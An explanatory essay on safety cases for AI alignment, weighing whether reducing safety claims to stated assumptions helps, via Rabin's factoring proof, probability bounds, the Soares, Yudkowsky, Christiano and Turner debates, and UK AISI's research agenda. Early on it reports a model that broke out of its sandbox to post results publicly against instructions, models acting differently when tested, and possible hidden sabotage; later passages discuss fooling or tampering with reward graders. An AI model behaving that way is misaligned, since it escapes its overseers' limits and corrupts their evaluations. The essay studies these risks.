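# Does Reducing AI Alignment to Stated Assumptions Make It Easier, or Only Move the Difficulty?

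## Claims, assumptions and reductions

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, rather than goals they may have acquired by accident in training. Researchers worry most about very capable systems, because one with the wrong goals could mislead its overseers or secretly sabotage their work. To argue that a given system is safe, some researchers derive that claim from a short list of stated assumptions. Cryptographers have argued this way since the late 1970s, showing that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve. Critics say that using this approach in alignment moves the hard part into the assumptions without making it easier.

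A system that works on its own for hours will meet situations that no tester thought of, so developers cannot rely only on the simpler method of testing it and watching what it does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to keep it off the open internet) and then posted the results on the public code site GitHub. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

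A system may also behave well only because it is under test. The UK AI Security Institute gave several models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage in one of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 Preview, but concedes that the tests might miss a model that held back until it was highly confident of not being caught. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can already tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. When a system is more capable than its judges, people may also be unable to tell whether what it did was good, even with the whole record in front of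 them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) centres on this problem.

So a developer who wants to call such a system safe has to argue for it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which is more accurate because some risk always remains.

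A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The claim is that the agent cannot send the company's files to anyone outside. The argument is that files can leave only over a network, that no network leads out, and that the agent cannot open one. The evidence is an inspection of the cabling and the record of a team of hackers who tried to get out and failed. There is also an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the hackers were at least as good at finding holes as the agent is. An "assumption" (or "premise") here means only a statement that the argument uses without proving it.

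Safety cases have so far been a poor fit for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that older safety cases rely on fixed system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, none of which a modern AI system has. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company listed safety cases among its new processes, but admitted that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

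The strictest kind of argument in a safety case is a reduction, which shows that the claim holds if certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers have the most practice with reductions.

### Factoring 77

Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proposed a scheme for signing electronic messages. Apart from one inessential term, it uses a single operation, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows N can do this. The owner, who knows the two primes, can also easily work back from a remainder to a number that produces it, but a forger has to do so without knowing the primes.

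Let N be 77, which is 7 × 11. The square of 2 is 4, and the square of 9 is 81, which leaves remainder 4 on division by 77, so 2 and 9 are both square roots of 4 modulo 77. The only others are 68 and 75, because a square root of 4 must leave either 2 or −2 on division by each of 7 and 11, and those two remainders together determine a number below 77. The number 9 leaves 2 on division by 7 but −2 on division by 11, so the difference 9 − 2 is a multiple of 7 but not of 11. The greatest common divisor (gcd) of that difference and 77 is therefore 7, which is a factor of 77. Computing a gcd is quick even for enormous numbers.

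Now suppose somebody has a program that, given a square, returns one of its roots. To factor N with it, pick a number k at random, square it, and give the program only the square. Say k was 2, so that the program receives 4:

| Root the program returns | Difference from 2 | gcd of the difference and 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 77, no use |
| 9 | 7 | 7, a factor |
| 68 | 66 | 11, a factor |
| 75 | 73 | 1, no use |

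Two of the four roots the program could return split N. The program receives only the square, which all four roots share, so its answer cannot depend on which root was k. Whatever it returns, there is an even chance that k belongs to the other pair, so that the answer splits N. This holds even if the program was designed to be as unhelpful as possible. A failed attempt can be repeated with a new k. It takes two tries on average, and the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand.

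Rabin then strengthened the result by showing that a program that finds roots for only one square in a thousand still yields the factors, after about two thousand runs. He cared about this case because a scheme that is hard to break on average but easy for one message in a hundred is commercially worthless, since a forger can search by computer for a useful payment order among the easy messages.

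Rabin proved that a feasible way of extracting roots gives a feasible way of factoring. It follows that if nobody can feasibly factor N, nobody can feasibly extract the roots. He assumed that nobody can feasibly factor N when N is very large, though small numbers such as 77 are easy to factor. The cryptographer Moni Naor states this assumption precisely in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). For a fixed size n, running time t and probability ε, he assumes that no algorithm running in time t can factor a random product of two n-bit primes with probability better than ε. Nobody can prove such a statement with present mathematics, so a security proof, in Naor's formulation, establishes that either the system is secure or the assumption is false. Goldwasser and Kalai conclude in *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015) that such proofs are only as good as the assumptions under them.

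Two features of the example matter later, and the first is the direction of the argument. In RSA, the better-known scheme of the same years, anyone who can factor N can break the scheme, but Rabin pointed out that nobody had shown the converse. Someone might therefore break RSA without factoring N, even if factoring is hard.

The other is that the proof covers only the claim as stated, which concerns a forger who must find roots unaided. An attacker who can send the owner squares of the attacker's own choosing, and get roots back as signatures, can run the procedure above with the owner in place of the program and recover the factors. Rabin saw this threat but thought it was minor because his scheme scrambles each message, with a random suffix, before the owner signs it. The theorem about roots and factors is true either way, but the scheme's safety depends on what an attacker may ask for,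 which is why a safety case specifies its setting.

### What a list of assumptions is worth

The general form has little to do with number theory. Suppose assumptions A1 to An together imply a claim C. Then C holds in every situation in which all the assumptions hold, and perhaps in others too. So

P(C) ≥ P(A1 and A2 and … and An).

Suppose a claim follows from four assumptions, the number of key claims in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, and somebody gives each an illustrative 95% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even if nobody knows how they depend on one another, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the claim is at least 80% likely.

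The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the logician's version of this, a theorem that Patrick Suppes established in 1966. It states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, the bound cannot be tightened without further information. Suppose there are four assumptions, each with a 5% chance of failing. In the worst case, the failures never overlap and the claim fails whenever any assumption does, which is 20% of the time. In the best case, all four fail together or not at all, and the chance that all hold is 95%. In this one respect, assumptions that share a weak point are better than assumptions with separate ones.

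A longer list of assumptions gives a weaker guarantee unless each assumption is more certain. If ten assumptions are each 95% likely, the probability that all of them hold is about 60% if they are independent and at least 50% however they depend on each other. With twenty, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero. To guarantee a claim at 99% from four assumptions, whatever their dependence, their combined uncertainty has to stay within one percentage point, so each needs to be about 99.75% likely. Splitting one vague premise into five precise ones therefore raises the guarantee only if the precise ones are much more certain than the vague one.

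If an argument needs only one of two premises to hold, on the other hand, the doubts about them no longer simply add up. The same is true of whole arguments, and Buhl and colleagues hope to combine theirs with others so that no single flaw is fatal. If two arguments for the same claim each have an 80% chance that their assumptions hold, and their failures are independent, there is a 4% chance that both fail. If the same mistake would defeat both, the second argument adds nothing.

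All of these figures are lower bounds on the probability that the claim is true, because a system can be safe for some unstated reason even if an assumption in its safety case is false. They also depend on the derivation containing no errors, which is also uncertain in a long argument about a neural network.

### What could get easier

The inequality also means that the assumptions together can never be more probable than the claim. They are always at least as strong as the claim, because they imply it and may imply much more. If difficulty means how much has to be true for a claim to hold, then no reduction, in cryptography or in alignment, has ever lowered a claim's difficulty. In the limiting case, the claim is its own assumption, as in the valid argument "the system is safe, therefore the system is safe." Naor opens his paper with an invented cryptographer, Alice, whose argument for her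 new signature scheme comes close to this. He asks whether her assumption is any weaker than the statement that the scheme is secure.

Rabin's result was still useful, although its claim and assumption are logically equivalent. Anyone who has the factors can extract the roots, and anyone who can extract the roots can get the factors. But the signature scheme was new in 1979 and no one had tried to break it, while mathematicians had long tried to factor large numbers and had found no fast method. A reader who trusted that record now had grounds to trust the scheme. People can have far better evidence for an assumption than they have for the claim directly, even when the assumption is the stronger statement.

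Difficulty can also mean how hard it is to find out that a claim is wrong. If factoring is easy, somebody can show it by publishing the factors of a large number, and anyone can check them by multiplying. Cryptographers treat this kind of checkability as one test of a good assumption. The claim that an AI system will never sabotage the people who rely on it has no such check, or none that comes early enough to be useful. Reducing that claim to assumptions helps if one of them could fail visibly in a laboratory, on a weaker system.

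A reduction can also make a problem easier in the everyday sense, so that it takes less work or people know where to begin. The assumption may be a question that an existing field knows how to approach, or one that a separate group can work on independently. This gain can come without the others. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model in training has not avoided strategies that would have earned it high reward. They say they do not know how to get one, but they are optimistic because they consider the problem relatively well defined, unlike "scheming", the looser notion of a model that hides its real aims. By their account, the assumption is easier to work on than the claim but currently no better supported.

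Defenders and critics of the method disagree about whether the assumptions beneath an alignment claim are better supported than the claim itself, or easier to test or work on, and whether that advantage outweighs the confidence lost by relying on several assumptions at once. The relocation objection is that a reduction only moves the difficulty into an assumption. As a point about logic this is of little interest, because it is true of every reduction, including Rabin's. It becomes a serious objection when a critic can show, for a particular list, that the assumption the claim depends on most is as poorly supported, as hard to test and as hard to work on as the claim was.

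## The objection that the difficulty only moves

People who object that a reduction only moves the difficulty may mean that every plan faces the same hard problem, no matter how the plan rearranges it. They may also mean that splitting the problem has produced parts harder than the whole, or that one of the assumptions restates the conclusion. Each objection would prove something different if it were right, and each threatens different reductions.

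### The hard part that stays

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the alignment of very capable AI, describes what he considers the hard part of alignment in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He calls it the "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not carry over with their abilities. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it gave them drives that served this end well for a long time. Then humans became clever enough to invent birth control, and the same drives no longer led as reliably to descendants.

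In a longer essay the same year, Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would deal with this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. One plan, which he associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, was to train AI systems to be truthful. If it worked, people could ask a system whether it was plotting anything. Soares objected that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system pursuing any chosen goal, even a simple physical one such as making as much diamond as possible. Truthfulness is a harder goal, because it depends on what the listener believes and on which omissions count as dishonest. So he read the plan as "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved". The person who wrote most of the truthfulness paper's appendix on alignment largely agreed. They had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central problems, and thought that the hard parts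 of making an AI truthful resemble those of making it aligned.

Another plan, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), was to train a second system, the reporter, alongside the first to report what the first one knows, so that developers could see bad plans forming and train them away. Soares argued that if the first system's abilities jump, the reporter either can no longer make sense of that system's new concepts or makes the same jump, in which case somebody would have to keep the reporter honest through a sharp left turn of its own. On this account, the difficulty has moved from the first system to the reporter. One of the ELK researchers replied that Soares had misunderstood the aim. They wanted answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge whether an action's consequences would be good, and did not expect this to handle a sharp left turn.

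Soares was also unimpressed by Evan Hubinger's plan to find a training method that yields capable, aligned AI systems and then make that method public so that everybody uses it. In his view, the plan assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds two more steps.

John Wentworth's research on "natural abstractions" looks for a common format that all minds might use for their concepts, so that people could read an alien mind's concepts and choose among them. Soares doubted that this research would work, but he praised it because success would solve a large part of the problem he cares about. He complains that few people work at all on that problem, which he called only "normally hard".

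If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, many safety arguments fail, because they use a model's behavior before its abilities jumped to draw conclusions about the model afterwards. His claim would not rule out an argument limited to a setting where no such jump can happen, provided there is good evidence for that limit. It also would not rule out an argument that explicitly assumes the model's goals survive the jump, though that assumption may be very hard to support.

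Several researchers whom Soares criticised rejected the premise. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considers hardly engage with a sharp left turn, explaining that he thinks one is unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and was puzzled by the confidence behind it. One reader used the evolutionary example to argue the opposite. Modern people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did, so behaviour in the ancestral environment predicts modern behaviour fairly well. AI developers also choose their system's training environment, which evolution never did. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out the opposing case that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Its author ended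 up mostly pessimistic.

### Amplification and the aligned superintelligence

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made the same charge in far more detail against a single proposal. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, had suggested building a capable aligned system out of weaker ones, in a procedure that *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* summarises. It begins with a person, H, and a simple AI agent, A[0]. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A[0], and the team can do more than one agent can. In the distillation step, developers train a new agent, A[1], as a fast, automated version of the whole team. H then works with copies of A[1], and so on:

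A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The safety argument is an induction. If A[0] is aligned and every round preserves alignment, then every later agent is aligned, however capable it becomes.

Yudkowsky attacked the second "if" in a critique that MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He pointed out that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole, using an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. The man's good character cannot influence those answers, because he doesn't understand them. Yudkowsky then imagined a team of agents who each work for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks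 that requires a real grasp of calculus. If no agent ever understands the technique, he argued, the team is blindly running a larger program that does, and the agents' good intentions cannot control what that program does.

Yudkowsky's second worry was about imitation. An exact copy of a good person is as good as the person, so exact imitation would preserve alignment from one round to the next. An inexact copy might behave in hidden ways. People can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but they have no comparable way to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A system that could imitate people exactly would avoid this problem, but it would need all their abilities on top of its own, so it would already be powerful and dangerous, and somebody would have to align it first. If the developers could already do that,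 Yudkowsky wrote, the scheme would rest on "an unspecified prior alignment schema". He concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned system "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

He also estimated how much human data it would take to train a million different predictors of human behaviour and discard the dishonest ones by comparing them with real people. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives a planted message one chance in a million. It then has to lower its probability for all other messages by only a millionth, so each real observation multiplies its odds against an honest rival by 0.999999. After a million observations, the odds have fallen to about 37% of what they were. Reaching a thousand to one against the dishonest predictor takes about seven million observations. Each observation is a person thinking for a day, so the total is some 19,000 years of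 human thought. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to allow for predictors that get lucky. Christiano thought that better mathematics could reduce the requirement to a small fixed number of observations per bad predictor, though by then he had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons.

Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate but denied ever claiming that aligned parts are enough. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the task is to start with weak agents that are free of them, combine the agents without introducing any, and repeat. He also did not rely on perfect imitation, and he named two further problems he would have to solve. The first, "informed oversight", is to enable a smarter overseer with some insight into a weaker agent's thinking to tell when an action has a hidden bad effect. The second, reliability, is to find the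 situations in which an agent would behave badly before it meets them. He wrote that if anyone showed him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

That reply partly answers the objection. Christiano's reduction produced premises that a critic could attack one at a time, though it did not make alignment easy. One premise, that people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, could be tested by experiment on simple tasks, and he proposed to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky that way. He also argued that MIRI's own theoretical research would run into the same difficulties and was mostly putting them off in the meantime.

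Yudkowsky's deeper point still stands, however. He could see no single setting of the scheme's free variables under which all of it worked. More exact imitation requires a more dangerous imitator, and the guarantee no longer holds with a weaker one. By the inequality for combined assumptions, two premises can each be 50% likely and still never hold together, in which case the reduction gives no support for its conclusion. A researcher who defends each premise separately, against a different critic each time, may never notice the conflict. Even so, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. He considered it a large and unusual accomplishment to squarely attack even one alignment difficulty, whatever other difficulties the idea brought with it.

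### What would count against the hard core

In 2022 Christiano argued that language models had made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse. He said the models imitated people inexactly but did useful work, broadly agreed with people about what one ought to do, and did not yet seem dangerous. He thought these qualities would probably last when many such systems worked together, though he said this was not clear. Soares replied that Yudkowsky's view didn't look much worse to him yet.

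Christiano complained that, as far as he could tell, nothing would contradict Soares's model until the very end. He said that might be a fair position, but he would not be persuaded without more of an argument or a different prediction about something observable. Soares answered that he would be surprised if language models improved smoothly until they could program projects as complex as Twitter with no human help. He also conceded that he lost a little credibility each day to Christiano's more specific forecasts. His example would test how far language models can go, but only indirectly whether alignment fails when abilities jump. He had written in his essay that he did not expect much more advance evidence on that question than people already had. A critic who holds that every reduction ends in an untestable premise is in an awkward position if the hard core can't be tested either. Soares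 could still be right, because a disaster may come without warning. But his objection then depends on an argument about how minds generalise, which readers have to judge on its merits, as they would any assumption on a safety researcher's list.

Soares and Christiano also disagree about method. Christiano looks for the hardest difficulties that he can state concretely, tries to solve those, and grows pessimistic about an approach only when he can see where it is stuck. Wentworth objected that this assumes that finding the right concrete statement is not itself the hard part. If it is, researchers who work only on what they can already state will fail automatically. Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal, as long as people can give examples of it, show how it defeats particular approaches, and say where in a given breakdown of the problem it will turn up.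 Wentworth basically accepted this. A reduction passes Christiano's test if a critic can identify a premise in it that the sharp left turn breaks and explain why. Christiano did not think that anyone had yet tied the sharp left turn to failed approaches in that way.

### Two problems harder than one

Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs with a formula, the loss function, and adjusting the network to improve its score. Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. "Outer alignment" means finding a loss function that captures what people want. "Inner alignment" means getting a model that pursues what the function measures, rather than some other goal that also scored well in training. If both hold, the model pursues what people want, so the division reduces alignment to two premises.

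*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, criticises a plan with three steps. Developers write a loss function so good that a very capable system could safely maximise it, which Turner calls "robust grading". They then train the system with that function, and get it to care only about the function's output. Turner thinks that all three steps are unnecessary, and that the first and the last may each be harder than the whole alignment problem.

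In discussing robust grading, Turner distinguishes an AI that cares about diamonds from one that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The second AI benefits from anything that fools the grader, so its designers have built an adversary and must defend the grader against it. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader for a real-world task has inputs that fool it. He adds that a physical device must produce the score, so a system that can act on the world can raise the score by altering the device. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective for human values, but also for making diamonds and for copying one strawberry and then stopping. Turner blames the approach, because the strawberry task should have been easy if the complexity of the goal were the obstacle.

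Turner objects to the second step because a loss function does not have to resemble the goal. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. He compares reward to a chisel, which need not resemble the statue. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not care about lifted paws, but the treats still produce a dog that stands up.

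Turner argues against the third step from the only known case in which human values have arisen. Human brains have reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising his brain's reward, and neither are people who care about their families. Past rewards shaped their values without making reward the goal. Under the split between inner and outer alignment, these values count as failures of inner alignment, so insisting on solving inner alignment rules out the only process known to produce human values. Turner estimates that this is about one bit of evidence, which should halve the odds a person gives to the split being the right approach.

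Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the outer premise and the inner premise a 5% chance each and treats them as independent. Together they guarantee only a 0.25% chance that the model is aligned. The true probability could be far higher if there are many other ways for a model to come out aligned. So Turner's argument, if it is right, shows that this pair of premises gives almost no assurance, and that people who work on them may be solving problems that nobody needs to solve. It does not show that alignment is hopeless. In Rabin's proof, the claim cannot be true while the assumption is false, because extracting the roots is feasible exactly when factoring is. To apply Turner's objection to another reduction, a critic has to describe a way in which the claim could be true while an assumption is false, as Turner does for his target with the example of people.

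The objection applies to any scheme whose safety needs a very capable system to maximise a judge's verdict, and Turner mentions debate between AI systems as a complicated way of choosing rewards. The objection is much weaker against looser versions of the split. Turner largely accepts one that Hubinger described to him, in which the rewards only have to produce the right values during training and the reward function need not be safe to maximise afterwards. Hubinger, who helped coin the terms, has said their biggest mistake is the assumption that the right way to align a model is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises it. After reading a draft, Christiano told Turner that, in the situations the system can reach, the reward need only match what people want closely enough that the system cannot predict where the two differ. This premise is weaker, but the tampering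 argument still applies wherever the system can reach the device.

Christiano also criticized the split, writing that it doesn't "carve the problem space cleanly enough to be good research problems". He preferred to divide the problem into low-stakes settings, where no single bad decision does irreparable harm, and high-stakes ones. This avoids the problem Turner raised, because if being aligned means being aligned in both kinds of setting, neither part can require more than the whole. Some researchers doubt, though, that any setting is low-stakes for a powerful enough system.

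A reviewer who accepted Turner's account of what a loss function does could not see why it was good news. The reviewer argued that if the function doesn't determine the model's goals, developers have less control than they thought and will probably get "some bizarre construction" whose values nobody could infer from how it was trained. Turner had written that alignment still seemed difficult to him, but not because people must grade the plans of a superintelligence that is trying to trick them. Another reader predicted that Turner's alternative would look more orthodox once he worked it out in detail. Turner pointed to his story of training an AI that values diamonds, which does not depend on a robust grader. The reader thought the reward would still have to stay correct on new cases, since mistakenly rewarding the system for cubic zirconia would shift its values. Turner did not see why a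 robust reward function was the natural remedy.

He had also said he would become more pessimistic if about a year passed without experimental results that the chisel picture had made possible. More than a year later, a reader asked him how that had turned out. Neither Turner nor Soares appears to have withdrawn his argument since.

Turner says people need to know how to produce "powerful human-compatible cognition" in large neural networks, after which the loss function would not matter. This is a reasonable description of the goal, but assuming it in a safety argument would mean assuming what the argument has to prove.

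### A premise that restates the conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to show that a system M, more capable than any person, takes only safe actions. The developer writes:

1. M takes an action only if an overseer approves it.
2. The overseer is aligned, so it approves only safe actions.

Therefore M takes only safe actions. The argument is valid, and engineers can support the first premise with permissions and logs. All the difficulty is in the second premise, whose assumptions depend on who the overseer is.

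| The overseer | What "the overseer is aligned" assumes |
|---|---|
| A second AI as capable as M, from the same kind of training | The original claim, about a different system |
| A weaker AI that reads proposals and cannot act | A claim about a system that people can test first, and another that it understands what M proposes |
| A person who can check every action in full | Ordinary care and honesty, but M's actions must stay simple enough to check |
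| Unspecified | Whatever the argument needs |

A reader can test a list of assumptions by replacing "the overseer" with "M" in the premise. If the result is the statement to be proved, the reduction has made the problem no easier unless someone can explain why the statement is easier to establish for the overseer than for M. A reduction can still help when its assumption is logically equivalent to the claim, as Rabin's was, because there may be much better evidence for the assumption, as there was in his case.

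This happened almost word for word in an online discussion of why alignment plans fail. One participant proposed a system that checks every planned action with an "ethical module" built on a language model, and said this reduced the problem to how capable the module is. Another asked how he would ensure that a network trained to be an ethical module actually was one. He replied that developers could test the module separately before it had any influence on the world, and that the system would control every input, so outsiders couldn't feed it trick questions. These are real advantages over M, and they make the premise different from the conclusion. The critic then pointed out that a module judging, say, designs for nanotechnology would need a great deal of technical knowledge. The more it needs, the closer it comes to being another M, and the advantage of testing it first shrinks.

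Christiano's amplification assumes that each agent is aligned when it joins the team that oversees the training of the next one. This can look circular in the same way, but the assumption always concerns an earlier and weaker agent, as in a proof by induction. Christiano stresses that the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training stays small throughout. The argument becomes circular only if the first agent, or one of the steps, already requires a powerful aligned system. That is why Yudkowsky concentrated on the imitator. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would also question the first agent, since even a weak one might need a learning process powerful enough to develop goals of its own.

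Even if an induction is not circular, the doubts about each round add up, as they do for any list of assumptions. For the induction to have a guaranteed 99% chance of holding through a hundred rounds, the chance of failure in each round would have to be about one in ten thousand, even if the first agent were perfect.

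## The case that stated assumptions are progress

Yudkowsky, who criticized Christiano's scheme in detail, also wants people to write down the assumptions behind a claim of safety. He argued for this in the 2017 MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, in which Coral, a computer security professional, advises Amber, a philanthropist. Coral thinks a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and she wants that story to use as few assumptions as possible. She advises Amber to write the story down, check that it includes all the factual assumptions, and then ask herself whether she believes them.

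Researchers who defend reductions in alignment also want the assumptions written down, because false assumptions are then easier to find, separate groups can work on separate assumptions, and changes to the list show whether the work is making progress.

### Finding the weak link

Coral begins with the limits of testing. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the universe ends, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Passing tests is therefore little evidence that the program will withstand an attacker, and its designers need another reason to trust it.

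Amber wants to protect a computer's password file by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral answers that this "just duplicates the problem at one remove", because an attacker may steal the key as well. Coral meets this relocation objection by having the computer store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

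The new design also has an unproven assumption, that nobody can reverse the hash. But Amber's old assumption covered every way anyone might ever read her disk, including ways she had never heard of. Specialists can spend years trying to reverse a hash function without access to her computer, and she can find out whether they have succeeded.

Coral also says an assumption should describe neutral facts, not the success of part of the system, so it rejects Amber's sample assumption, "The login system works to keep out attackers." The premise "the overseer is aligned" breaks the same rule. The rule would allow a statement that the overseer rejected all 1,000 file-deleting plans that testers showed it, but the argument would then need another premise to connect those plans with the ones the overseer will meet in use.

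Yudkowsky gives an example from a discussion about how to measure improvement in an AI system that runs overnight. The other person thought such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess. If the system suspends itself whenever its measured improvement passes a threshold, and waits for a programmer to check it, the safety argument no longer relies on an assumption about how fast AI can improve. It still assumes that the measurement and the suspension work, but Yudkowsky would rather worry about that than about a system that does harm even when it works as designed.

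In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky has Coral compare a security plan to a startup's business plan. She says business plans always turn out to be wrong, but founders still need to write one to see whether their beliefs are consistent and which to test first, and to notice when one turns out to be false. Similarly, in alignment, outsiders found an error in a published theorem about debate. They could check the theorem because its authors had written it out.

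This method cannot find assumptions that people don't notice they are making. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained bank account details and information about military bases in Iraq. Probably nobody at those companies had written the assumption down. Coral has no procedure for finding such gaps, and she introduces her advice to write down the story by saying it probably won't work.

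Yudkowsky's standard is also much higher than that of a typical alignment proposal. The LessWrong wiki entry *Security Mindset* summarises it as an argument that reaches a meaningful guarantee from few assumptions, all very certain. Coral distrusts designs that pile up defences, each of which might work. She says that if an amateur encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in a row, an intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, will break all of them in an afternoon. An alignment argument that depends on several open research problems fails this standard. Defenders of such arguments mostly agree, and present them as research plans.

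### Holes for other people to fill

In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute published a research agenda of this kind. The team thought that researchers often can't tell which problems matter most, because that depends on what everyone else is doing, so they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to run experiments on and neglect others. The team proposed to take a promising alignment method, sketch the safety case that a developer would have to make for it, and mark each claim that nobody can yet support. It would then look for experts in established fields, such as theoretical computer science, who do not yet work on alignment, and fund them to find the missing support. In a talk given shortly before the agenda was published, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) hoped to turn assumptions into "crisp theoretical statements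 or clean evaluations" that many people could attempt in parallel.

The team chose to argue for honesty first because a dishonest system could hide its other faults, while people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action would cause harm. The team also finds honesty easier to define precisely than other parts of alignment. It wants to support the claim with what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. The team would also need evidence that real training comes close to the result in the proof. Pfau described this as a middle course between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a complete proof about a particular model, which seems too hard.

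The team's worked example is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judgement decides the reward. The sketch has four main premises: that training taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behaviour stays similar in deployment, and that being right most of the time is enough. These premises depend on solving narrower problems, such as "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the inputs on which a model that appears to behave well would misbehave. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can work on this problem without decoding a whole network, while those who design oversight methods can assume it is solved and work on their own part.

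The team claims that most of its open problems are "parallelizable and modular", meaning that they do not depend on progress elsewhere and that a newcomer can understand them without the full safety case. It estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using existing problems alone. Some of its problems are experimental, such as whether small changes to the answers within a debate upset the final result in practice, and others are mathematical, including the no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Dividing the work this way may produce useful results even if the overall plan fails, and one reader who did not expect debate to work welcomed the agenda for that reason.

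The Institute then raised money for outsiders. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and sorted its research questions by academic discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own. It also accepted proposals outside its list, and work on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from systems that attempt it. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026:

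| Stage of the first round | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Proposals on the shortlist | 101 |
| Projects with grants | 60 |
| Total funding | £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI |

The projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects.

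The Institute described three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get. This last project bears on what training converges to, one of the holes in the debate safety case. The announcement does not link any of the three to a particular premise, so the Alignment Project looks more like a broad research fund than an effort to fill one list of holes.

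UK AISI promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for the summer of 2026. By August, the project's website was closed to applications, and the Institute thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. The site lists the funding amounts and the number of projects but no research findings. Projects funded in February had only had a few months to produce any.

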